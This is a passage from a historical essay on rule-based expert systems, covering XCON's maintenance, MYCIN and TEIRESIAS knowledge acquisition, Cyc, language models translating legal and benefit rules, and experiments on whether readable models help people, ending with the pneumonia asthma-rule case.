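Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while Digital was still writing XCON's successor in it. They could examine whether the new structure ought to make changes easier, but nobody had maintained the new program long enough to compare the work involved. One of the three, Judith Bachant, worked for Digital and had helped develop RIME. Their paper is therefore much better evidence of XCON's problems than of whether RIME fixed them. By 1989, when Barker and O'Connor's *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* looked back on a decade of lessons, XCON was one of a group of configuration systems at the company, so Digital had not given up on the approach.

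### How far to trust the company's figures

Nearly everything known about XCON comes from people who built it or worked for its owner, Digital, which had commercial reasons to promote it. According to Polit, Digital had been the main supplier of computers to AI laboratories in the 1970s, and XCON suddenly gave it the image of a leader in applying AI. McDermott admits that the people closest to the program mostly believed in it and were "willing to shut their eyes" when it had problems. The reported savings are internal estimates, and I know of no outside audit of them.

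Digital's complaints about its best-known program are more credible than its claims of success, because the company gained nothing by publishing that the program was getting harder to change. McDermott didn't benefit from his figure of 40% either.

Even when reported accurately, the rate of 50% a year is hard to interpret because it combines updates for new Digital products, such as a disk drive, with corrections to rules that had always been wrong and repairs to damage done by earlier changes. Only the repairs would show how badly the rules interfered with one another. A conventional program would also have had to keep up with the new products, but there is none to compare with XCON because Digital's several earlier attempts to write one had failed.

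### Other rule bases

XCON was unusually large. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a software commentator's recollections of the period, says that good commercial tools handled hundreds of rules easily, that thousands were a test, and that only a few expert systems were that complex. XCON's rate of change was less unusual, at least among programs that configure products. Wright and colleagues found that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast as Digital's computers.

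A smaller program in a more stable field also kept growing. Garvan-ES1, which added comments to laboratory reports on thyroid hormone tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, went into routine use in the mid-1980s. *Maintaining an Expert System* (1989), by Paul Compton and colleagues, describes its upkeep. Experts accepted about 96% of its comments at the start and about 99.7% after several years of corrections, during which the rule base roughly doubled. The added rules raised accuracy by less than four percentage points, but they removed more than nine in ten errors, which matters to a laboratory that issues thousands of reports. Thyroid disease changed little over those years. Most of the growth came from cases that the experts had not thought to mention, so a rule base can need a lot of maintenance even without a stream of new products.

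Garvan-ES1's maintainers could read every rule, but had to check that a correction for one patient did not spoil the comments on others. Compton and Bob Jansen therefore developed ripple-down rules, a method that restricts where a correction can apply. Suppose a rule says that a high level of the hormone TSH indicates an underactive thyroid. The program applies it to a patient who already takes thyroxine, the usual treatment, and the expert objects that the comment should say the dose may be too low. The program shows the expert the earlier case for which the rule was written, and the expert picks the thyroxine as a difference between the two patients. The program then attaches a new rule to the old one as an exception, and considers it only when the old rule has applied. The new rule cannot affect any other part of the rule base, and the earlier patient still gets the right comment.

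A hospital pathology laboratory in Sydney used the method in the early 1990s for a program called PEIRS. Pathologists added the rules themselves during their ordinary work, usually in a few minutes each, and the rule base grew to around 2,000 rules without a knowledge engineer to maintain it. This is the clearest success in the record of rule maintenance, though the account again comes from the method's developers. The success owes little to readability in the usual sense. Pathologists could correct PEIRS easily because each change had a limited effect and came with a test case. They only had to compare two cases, not read the rule base. Anyone who did read it would find exceptions to exceptions, in the order in which problems arose. The same knowledge might also appear in several places, because an exception to one rule doesn't change the neighbouring rules.

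AT&T's PROSE, a program that produced price quotations and factory orders for telephone equipment, replaced most free-standing rules with structured descriptions of the products. One type of shelf, for example, has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack must share, so the number of signal packs cannot exceed seven minus the number of monitoring packs. PROSE kept this limit in its description of the shelf, along with the permitted ranges of the shelf's other attributes, so a maintainer could look in one place to see what constrained the shelf. In XCON, the same limit might have been a condition in any rule that added a pack.

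The descriptions were also easier for a computer to check. PROSE's language, C-Classic, works out which descriptions are special cases of others and often reports a contradiction before anyone runs the program. Wright and colleagues compare this to a programming language rejecting text where a number is required. With a little help, equipment experts could read the descriptions, and they corrected misunderstandings in review meetings. A manual specification for one product had taken 7 to 14 days to reach the factory, whereas PROSE could deliver a valid order on demand. The same descriptions could be used to check an order that a customer had drawn up by hand.

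PROSE still used some rules, and its language could not express a plain "or" or "not", although its builders say this caused no major problems. They were describing their own system while it was fairly new, so their account does not settle whether PROSE aged better than XCON. It does suggest that XCON's trouble came partly from scattering one product's constraints over many independent rules, since AT&T's knowledge was just as explicit and its products changed nearly as fast.

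### Did expert systems fail commercially?

T. Grandon Gill's *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (*MIS Quarterly*, 1995) is the fullest count of what became of early commercial systems. Gill surveyed nearly 100 systems from the first wave of the early and mid-1980s. Most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. He found that the most important reasons for the losses were managerial: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities shifted. Technical performance and economic results did not explain the losses.

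Two of these reasons fit XCON's history closely. Digital's staff could read every one of the program's rules, but they still needed a year to take it over from McDermott. If only the person who wrote a condition remembers its purpose, a company that loses its developers loses part of the system too. This would explain how a program could meet its technical goals and still become impossible to keep, though Gill did not test it. The same reasons might also apply to ordinary programs, and Gill's survey has no comparison group to show how many of those would have survived the same five years.

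In 1984, well before the losses began, Drew McDermott of Yale described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years, despite the commercial activity. He was speaking at a panel later printed as *The Dark Ages of AI*. These researchers feared that the public expected too much and that a collapse would follow. By the end of the decade, several companies that sold expert-system tools were in trouble, and many histories of AI treat this as the failure of the whole approach.

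Others argue, with solid evidence, that rule-based methods survived by becoming ordinary software. Charles Forgy devised the Rete algorithm to quickly find the rules that match working memory. It made large programs like XCON practical, and later business-rule products such as Drools are based on it. Neuron Data, an expert-system company of the 1980s, turned its technology into a business-rules product that now belongs to the credit-scoring company FICO. Companies use these products, which hardly anyone calls expert systems, to write policies on matters such as loans and insurance as if-then rules, separate from the rest of the program.

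The two sides are largely describing different things. Gill counted individual systems, most of which fell out of use, while the argument about absorption concerns the technique, which survived. The technique's survival is little evidence that people solved the maintenance problem, because a company that writes its loan policy as rules can end up in Digital's position once it has several thousand of them.

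## Field studies of getting knowledge from experts

The builders of early expert systems usually had to get knowledge by talking to a few specialists, whereas a company that turns its loan policy into rules can start from a written policy. This was so slow and costly that people in the field called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

MYCIN's builders trace the problem to DENDRAL, the chemistry program of the 1960s. In *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of their 1984 book, they recall that an early version kept the atomic weight of carbon in the program code. Computer memory was limited, so the programmers included only the elements they expected to need, and they had to edit the code for each new element or isotope. Adding a fact became trivial once they moved such facts into separate lists, but they still had the harder job of finding out which facts and rules a chemist used.

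Edward Feigenbaum, who began DENDRAL with Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, is most often cited for the word "bottleneck". In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) calls the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful AI programs. He thought most of an expert's knowledge was good guesses and good practice, learned from experience and not recorded in textbooks. The expert was willing to share it but could not, because he "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Feigenbaum believed a second person could still uncover it by careful analysis while the expert worked through many specific problems.

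His opening example is PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at a hospital in San Francisco. Engineers and a lung physiologist worked through 100 cases, chosen to cover the range of diseases, and wrote 55 rules that ran on MYCIN's inference engine. As the rules accumulated, gaps in them and wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them sometimes surprised or frustrated the physiologist. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the two had to match on severity.

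Acquiring the knowledge for PUFF took less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time, which is surprisingly little for an example in a paper often cited on the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. It suggests that acquisition could go quickly when the task was narrow, the inference engine already existed and somebody had collected the right cases. However, PUFF is a favourable example, picked by the head of the group that built it.

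### Six steps, repeated

For MYCIN the work took years. Once the engineer and the expert had agreed on the basic terms, they went round the same loop:

1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the rule base.
3. The engineer runs some old cases to see whether the answers are still right.
4. If an old case has gone wrong, the two discuss it and return to step 1.
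5. The expert tries new cases until one goes wrong.
6. If a substantial number of new cases go well, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

MYCIN's builders considered the time this loop took one of the key problems in building an expert system. They automated what they could, for example by running a library of test cases overnight and recording which advice had changed. But much of the time, especially in the early years, was spent outside the loop, changing the engine to handle new kinds of knowledge and trying to understand how the specialists saw infectious disease as a whole. The builders describe the first stage, helping an expert organise a subject, as the most difficult. They also suspected that the vocabulary experts use with novices, such as the engineer, is not good enough for expert problem solving.

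The builders had assumed at the start that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the others, and that experts did not need to know how the engine used a rule. Both assumptions would have made the work easier if true. In practice, some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly because they could not choose a certainty factor without something to compare it with. Experts also sometimes needed to know how the engine used a rule. The builders later thought they had underestimated both the intellectual effort involved and how much an expert needed to know about the whole system.

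Jan Aikins of the MYCIN group wrote a small program to count how often each rule succeeded. Some rules never succeeded, although the engine tried them many times. A few of these covered rare circumstances and were worth keeping, but others had conditions that were too specific, perhaps because someone had copied them wrongly. Other rules succeeded every time, occasionally in cases where they should not have. The builders had been able to read all these rules, but the rules drew their attention only after the count.

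### TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program meant to replace the engineer by letting a doctor correct MYCIN directly. Davis reasoned that experts find it hard to answer a general question, such as what a program should know about a patient, but much easier to look at one wrong answer, with the facts and rules behind it, and say what the program missed.

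In his published example, MYCIN concludes that a patient's blood infection is due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert objects that the list should include *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus* instead of *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS shows him the rule that produced *Pseudomonas*, which applied partly because MYCIN had not worked out the organism's category. He replies that the category should have been Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes the other three. The program then prints the two rules that might have reached that conclusion and marks the condition that failed in each. He accepts both as correct and says a rule is missing.

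The expert types a new rule with two conditions, that the infection is a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood itself) and that the sample came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS prints its interpretation of the rule, which has four conditions, including one the expert never wrote, that the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program had matched his words to its stored terms and matched "infection" to the wrong one. He corrects the interpretation in a few exchanges. TEIRESIAS then reruns the case, and all three errors are gone.

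Before the rerun, the program suggests adding a condition that the organism entered the body through the gut. Its statistical summaries of the existing rules show that rules like this one usually mention where the organism entered, and in this patient it was the gut. The expert agrees. Davis admits that such a guess is not necessarily right, since the expert may want a more general condition. Anyone who read the finished rule would naturally take all three conditions for medical judgement, but one of them came from a pattern in the other rules and the details of a single case.

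TEIRESIAS also prompted the expert to record why he had added the rule. Davis included this step because the project's doctors had occasionally been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make very little sense. In the example, the recorded reason is that MYCIN had failed to conclude the category, and so had wrongly concluded *Pseudomonas*. A later reader can learn from this which mistake the rule repaired, but not why a blood infection that entered through the gut points to this family of bacteria.

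The example is a demonstration. Davis had created the fault by deleting one rule, and the program addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis". He thought adding one rule at a time suited the later stages of building, when only a few rules were missing. He also warned that the program's expectations came from the existing rules, so if those were wrong, it might continue "stubbornly down the wrong path". According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the infectious-disease specialists never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely. The builders still considered it a success because it showed that a specific wrong answer focuses an expert's attention.

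### Watching the engineers at work

Most accounts of how expert systems were built come from their builders. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, spent several years from 1986 as a participant observer in expert-system laboratories. She studied what knowledge engineers did every day and what they meant by words like "knowledge". She reported her findings in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993).

The engineers Forsythe observed spoke of knowledge as a substance they could extract from one person and put into a machine. They counted as knowledge what an expert could state as explicit, general rules. They tended to find interviews frustrating and inefficient, and many hoped to automate them. They usually relied on a single expert and seldom watched that expert at work. This was a strange approach to an anthropologist, because people's accounts of what they do often differ from what they do. Much of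 a specialist's skill also depends on colleagues, local routines and things that everyone in the workplace takes for granted, which do not come up in an interview. Forsythe connected these omissions with the brittleness of the finished systems.

She observed and interpreted work in a limited number of laboratories, so her evidence doesn't show how common each habit was across the industry. She also didn't compare systems built from interviews with systems built by watching experts. But some work from inside the field supports her. She had already written a paper on the pitfalls of interviewing experts with Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's leaders. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of acquisition methods, concludes that builders had documented their methods poorly and often tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. It found no method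 that was best in every situation. *Pragmatic considerations for effective knowledge acquisition* (Poulymenakou, Cornford and Whitley, 1990) argues that the usual techniques unduly restrict which issues people in organisations consider, above all in managerial work.

In their 1988 article *The Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck*, Cullen and Bryman drew on a survey of expert-system projects to question whether acquiring knowledge was really the main obstacle. Such a survey depends on what builders report about their own projects, but other evidence points the same way. Building PUFF took little of its expert's time, MYCIN's programmers spent much of their time on the inference engine, and Gill blamed the loss of early commercial systems mainly on management.

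Part of the disagreement comes from the word "bottleneck", which suggests that all the knowledge is available and is only slow to collect. Some projects did have that problem, and better tools or more engineers would help them. Forsythe complains about knowledge that never enters the system, however long the interviews last. A project can finish on time and under budget and still have this second problem, and its builders would have no reason to mention it in a survey.

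### What readers of a rule base cannot see

A rule base is therefore a record of what experts managed to say, as an engineer understood it, and its gaps are as hard to see as the missing advice about fluids in cholera. Davis ran into this problem when he tried to make TEIRESIAS report the gaps in its own knowledge. It ranked topics by the number and strength of their rules, and reported, for instance, that it had only two rules for concluding that an organism might be enterococcus. But two rules may be enough for one topic when a hundred are too few for another. Some items, such as a patient's name, need no rules because nobody deduces them. Davis concluded that there appeared to be "no easy ways" to use a knowledge base's contents to deduce what it lacks.

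Even when an expert system contains a piece of knowledge, its form may hide what kind of statement it is. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by the builders of MYCIN, gives examples. The statement that *E. coli* is a gram-negative rod is a definition, while the statement that streptomycin can cause deafness describes cause and effect. A statement that left-handed people have had proportionally more *E. coli* infections at one hospital would describe a coincidence. MYCIN could hold all of these as rules of the same form, and a reader without medical training could not tell which one to throw out. Clancey found that the doctors themselves often could not say why a rule was correct.

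The cases that the expert and the engineer worked through are probably a better guide to the gaps in a system's knowledge than its rules are. PUFF's rules came from 100 cases, so a lung specialist could check which kinds of patient were missing from the list. Cases that no one had mentioned also kept Garvan-ES1, the thyroid program, growing.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat proposed writing down the knowledge that experts leave unsaid. For example, neither experts nor textbooks mention that people stop buying things once they are dead. Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and in the mid-1990s the project moved to a separate company, Cycorp. In a 1985 paper, he and his colleagues proposed Cyc as a remedy for brittleness and, in the words of the full title, "knowledge acquisition bottlenecks". The plan was for staff to enter everyday facts by hand in a logical language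 until the program had enough of them to learn the rest by reading.

Facts written separately soon contradict each other. For example, "there are no vampires" conflicts with "Dracula is a vampire". Cyc's staff dealt with this by dividing the knowledge base into thousands of "microtheories", each a context with its own assumptions, so that a statement about a novel need not agree with one about biology. This is a sensible solution, but anyone reading a single assertion also has to know which contexts it applies in.

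In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), the most thorough retrospective since Lenat's death in August 2023, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years. Lenat's plan implied about 700 rules per person-year, while the final totals imply about 15,000 assertions. Rules and assertions are not equivalent, because many assertions are simple facts, but slow data entry does not seem to have been the problem. The staff entered over a hundred times as many items as Lenat had thought necessary, and the program still did not reach the point where it could continue learning on its own.

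Cyc's abilities are hard to establish because Cycorp published little and kept most of the knowledge base private. It released a partial version, OpenCyc, and withdrew it in 2017. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited in 1994 with a list of general-knowledge questions and found most of them well beyond the program. Cycorp had paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to help researchers find suitable patients in its records. Liu thinks such work resembled ordinary expert-system and database contracts. If so, the work is weak evidence about the value of common sense.

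The nearest thing to an independent test is Project Halo, which Paul Allen's company Vulcan funded in the early 2000s. Three teams, one of them from Cycorp, had four months to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Chemists then marked their programs' answers to unseen questions modelled on the Advanced Placement tests that American school students take. The best result was roughly a passing grade. Cycorp's program did not come first, despite its large store of general knowledge. The organisers put the cost of encoding at around $10,000 per page, even though the textbook was well organised and its authors had already put the knowledge into words.

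Lenat never accepted that the approach had failed. A few weeks before he died, he published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They argue that language models produce fluent text without reliable reasoning, and that explicit, hand-checked knowledge like Cyc's could make up for this. Stephen Wolfram, who makes mathematical software and had known Lenat for decades, wrote a sympathetic memoir soon afterwards. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, had earlier called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it always needed more hand-entered knowledge and could not learn by itself. Liu also considers Cyc a failure, and strong evidence against building general intelligence out of logic.

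The critics have the stronger case on Cyc's original aim. Lenat and Marcus may still be right that explicit knowledge is useful for checking other programs, but we can't tell from Cyc's record, because hardly anyone outside the company could test it. Cyc's size also makes it hard to call readable. Someone who read one assertion every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 42 years to read all 30 million, slightly longer than it took to write them.

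### Rules written by language models

Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, have acquired much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted, though not in a form that anyone can read. They can also write rules, which revives the hope behind META-DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum's group built because it considered acquiring knowledge the bottleneck. META-DENDRAL used laboratory data on known compounds to work out rules for how molecules break apart. In some tests it recreated rules that chemists had already supplied, and for one family of molecules it found new ones that experts judged excellent. A language model usually starts from a document, such as a statute, an insurance policy or a medical guideline, rather than from measurements.

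Janatian, Westermann and colleagues (2023), in *From Text to Structure*, had GPT-4 turn legislation into the step-by-step question paths that a legal advice program uses, a task that had needed trained staff. In blind comparisons with hand-made paths, people rated 60% of the model's versions as equivalent or better and 40% as worse.

Work from 2025 mostly finds that models do well with help. In *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center tested them on American public benefits such as food assistance and Medicaid. The models extracted rules better when given the official documents and a carefully designed template, and wrote better code when the policy was simple and the instructions were detailed. Public chatbots gave mixed answers and often presented wrong information in an easily understood form. The researchers concluded that people have to review what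 the models produce.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues, in *From Legal Text to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, split the Australian consumer code for telecommunications into short passages and had models translate each one into a logic of duties and permissions. With good prompts, the translations matched the experts' versions well. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, in *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning*, combined a language model with a program that computes the tax due from logical rules. Translating the tax rules once, in advance, and showing the model examples of correctly translated cases greatly improved the results.

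The tests in these last two studies depend on work that experts had already done by hand. Horner and colleagues could measure agreement because specialists had formalised the same code. The tax cases come from a collection whose makers had also written the relevant statutes in a logic language, and their version solves every case. Without such a reference, someone who understands the document has to check a new translation before anyone can say how accurate it is.

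A faulty translation can be hard to spot because it usually still runs. Under the American food assistance rules, most households must pass two income tests, one before deductions and one after, but a household with an elderly or disabled member only has to pass the second. Suppose a model leaves out "or disabled". The resulting rules are readable, do not contradict one another and cover every household, so a formal check like the one Suwa and colleagues built would pass them. Someone would find the mistake only by comparing the rule with the regulation or by testing a case with a disabled applicant.

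One way to reduce the checking is to have the model translate several times and compare the versions. Bayless and colleagues at Amazon Web Services did this in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and report that when their system labeled a statement valid under a policy, it was right more than 99% of the time. However, the company tested its own method, and a cautious system can reach such a figure by not approving many true statements. Comparing versions also catches one-off mistakes better than misreadings, because if a policy sentence is ambiguous and the model misreads it the same way each time, the versions will agree.

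Models have become much stronger since these experiments, so a current model would probably make fewer errors. Experts would still have a great deal to read. If a model writes 1,000 rules in an afternoon and a specialist needs five minutes to check each one against the source, the checking takes 83 hours, more than PUFF's physiologist spent on the whole project. For documents, then, the bottleneck has largely moved from writing to checking. This saves time where checking is quicker than writing, as it probably is for a long statute.

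PUFF's rules were in no medical textbook, so a model that only translates documents would not have found them. But a model could propose what an expert forgot. Asked what else a cholera patient needs besides tetracycline, a current model would very likely mention fluids, and a doctor would recognise at once that this was right. Davis wanted experts to answer focused questions of this kind, which is easier than reciting everything they know. In his own example, though, the expert typed "Y" when TEIRESIAS suggested an extra condition that looked like the ones in other rules, which shows the risk that experts will simply accept a plausible suggestion.

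## Experiments on whether people can use a readable model

Being able to read TEIRESIAS's suggestion did not ensure that Davis's expert judged it well. Likewise, people who can read a whole model may still be unable to predict what it will do, notice when it is wrong, or make better decisions with its help. Researchers have tested these abilities in controlled experiments with models much smaller than MYCIN.

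### Two ways to understand a model

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Two of the meanings he distinguished matter most here. A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. It is simulatable if a person can consider the whole model at once, or can work through every calculation from the facts of a case to the answer in a reasonable time. The builders of expert systems meant roughly "decomposable" when they called a model readable, whereas a simulatable model is one whose behaviour a reader can predict.

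Being able to work through a model by hand is separate from understanding what its parts mean. A person with a calculator could work through a neural network of 20 weights in a few minutes, although none of the weights would mean anything to them. Most of XCON's rules meant something to a person who knew the computers, but configuring one order took about a thousand steps. Lipton concluded that rule-based systems, decision trees and linear models (which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results) are not automatically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

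He also pointed out that a large model can take little work to follow through one case. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 possible outcomes takes only ten yes/no questions to reach an answer for any one patient. A doctor could easily check that answer without knowing what the tree would do for most other patients.

Even a decomposable model can mislead people who read its parts separately. Lipton's example is a linear model that predicts flu. The weight on vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who saw only a positive weight could conclude that vaccines cause flu. Heckerman's earthquake rule had the same problem, because its correct weight depended on whether the alarm had sounded.

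### Tables, trees and rules

Early experiments mostly compared formats. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, tested inexperienced users on a credit-scoring task. The users preferred decision tables and answered more accurately with them than with the other formats. Similarly, the cancer specialists on the ONCOCIN team at Stanford found tables of rules much easier to understand than the rules one at a time.

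Other comparisons have had different results. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1992 experiment in which users preferred trees to tables, and a 2016 experiment in which people worked faster and more accurately with a set of independent rules than with an ordered list. A rule in an ordered list applies only if none of the earlier ones do, so readers have more to keep in mind. Lage and colleagues complain that such comparisons rarely identify which property of a format makes it easy to use, so the results are hard to apply to new cases.

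The number of parts in a model is also an unreliable guide to how easily people understand it. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (2014) reviews research in which people found a few long rules harder to understand than a larger number of short ones with the same total size. In another experiment, some people found larger trees easier to understand than smaller ones. The review suggests that the small trees probably disagreed with what the users already knew. If so, people who call a model comprehensible may partly mean that they agree with it, and they may miss errors in rules that fit their expectations.

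### What slows a reader down

Lage and colleagues tried to measure what makes rules hard to use. They recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and did not take too long over any question. Participants read rules about what to recommend to aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Half the experiments were about recipes and half about medicines. One rule, paraphrased, recommends dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the day is rainy.

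Each participant answered three kinds of question: what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, and whether the answer would change if one fact changed. The researchers varied the rule sets and measured how long correct answers took. The table gives the average number of seconds each change to the rules added.

| Change | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
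| One more rule | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in every recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept to work out | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining the concepts by name instead of spelling them out inside the rules | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Asking whether one changed fact would change the answer, instead of asking for the recommendation | 14 to 20 | 9 to 21 |

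New concepts had a statistically clear effect in both settings. More rules and longer recommendations had clear effects in only one, and the effect of repetition could be due to chance.

A new concept here is an intermediate conclusion, like MYCIN's "compromised host", which the reader has to establish before using the rule that mentions it. Expert systems depend on chains of such conclusions. Surprisingly, naming the concepts made people slower, although a name shortens the rules that use it. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may process one long line faster than two short ones. They did not test whether familiar names would help, and a doctor who already knows what a compromised host is would probably gain more from the name than a participant reading about aliens.

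Questions about a changed fact matter most for correcting a system, because a maintainer has to ask what will happen if something is different. People usually took longest on these questions, and they got more of them wrong. In the experiments on the size of the rule set, the odds of answering them correctly were at most a quarter of the odds of correctly stating the recommendation.

None of the changes to the rules reliably affected accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for readable rules, since people could still use ten of them correctly if they took longer. But the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who failed the practice questions. They expected the slower answers to become wrong under a time limit.

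### Clear models and bad predictions

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both whether people could follow a rule correctly and whether they knew when to disregard it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment.

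Only the presentation of the model varied. Some people saw its weights, and others saw a black box that gave only the predicted price. For some the model used all eight facts, and for others it used just the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The clear two-fact model calculated the price as $350,000 for each bathroom, plus $1,000 for each square foot, minus $260,000.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those with the clear two-fact model guessed its predictions best. The published statistics imply a large advantage, roughly 0.9 standard deviations over the average of the other groups. The second experiment repeated the first with prices a tenth as high and found about the same advantage.

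People who could see all the weights of the eight-fact model did worse at guessing its predictions than people who saw a black box. Presumably the black-box group guessed from common sense, which came closer to the model's predictions than trying to use eight weights did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

People could predict what the clear two-fact model would do, but this did not lead them to use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs, although on average they would have done better by copying the model. In the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment did not clearly show this difference.

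To test whether people would notice a serious mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, and priced the apartment at about $1.5 million. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The gap was small in the first experiment, about $37,000 or a fifth of a standard deviation, and was about a third of a standard deviation in the second. Results were more mixed for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people with no model estimated its price better than people who had one.

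Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The weights may have distracted people from the odd layout. People with the clear model could also work out the inflated price for themselves, and may then have stuck close to it. Those with a black box tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they expected it to predict a lower price than it did. They used the model better despite understanding it less well, apparently because this lower guess left them with a more sensible estimate of their own.

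The last two experiments tested ways of avoiding the problem. In the third, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and the difference between clear and black-box models disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people with the clear model again corrected it less than those with the black-box model, by roughly a third of a standard deviation, but there was no reliable difference among those who saw it. Participants in this experiment also weren't asked to guess the model's prediction, so sticking to that guess cannot be the whole explanation.

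This is strong evidence that seeing how a model works does not automatically help people catch its errors. How far the result extends is less clear, because the participants were members of the public doing one task with linear models. The researchers caution that results might differ with experts or rule lists.

The researchers also mention, in favour of readable models, that they designed the misleading apartments by looking at the weights, where they could see that the model would greatly overprice extra bathrooms. They had time to think and were looking for a way to make the model fail, while their participants were trying to price an apartment.

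### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s pneumonia project that gives the best-known example of people finding a fault by reading a model. Researchers from several institutions compared ways of predicting which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

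Another method in the comparison, which was less accurate, learned if-then rules from the patients' records. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract, the team asked its doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had usually admitted these patients straight away, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

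The rule therefore described the records accurately but would have been dangerous for deciding whom to admit. A hospital that followed it would have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had kept their risk low. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care and the rule would have improved the model's score.

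The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma was protective. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received prompt treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

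Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem two decades later with a model that added up a separate curve for each factor, such as age or temperature, plus a few terms for pairs of factors. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. It scored 0.857, slightly above the less readable methods, which scored 0.846 and 0.849. The asthma term, one of 56, again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected the same cause and recommended further investigation.

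This kind of model is easier to check than a set of chained rules. Each term adds points to the total independently of the others, so someone who reads the asthma curve knows how many points it adds for any patient. An expert can delete or redraw a term without changing the rest. In XCON, by contrast, a rule's effect could depend on what other rules had done many steps earlier.

Even here, the reader had to know what the model was for. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) says that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die given the usual care. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs the repaired version. The unrepaired model's terms are the same whoever uses it, so a reader can't tell from them which use it suits.

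The asthma case is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal a flaw that accuracy scores don't show. But it comes from people who advocate readable models, and it doesn't show how many flaws readers missed. The rule was also unusually easy to question, since even someone without medical training might find it odd. And readers had a rule to question, whereas in the cholera case the problem was something missing from MYCIN's rules.

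### Rudin's argument

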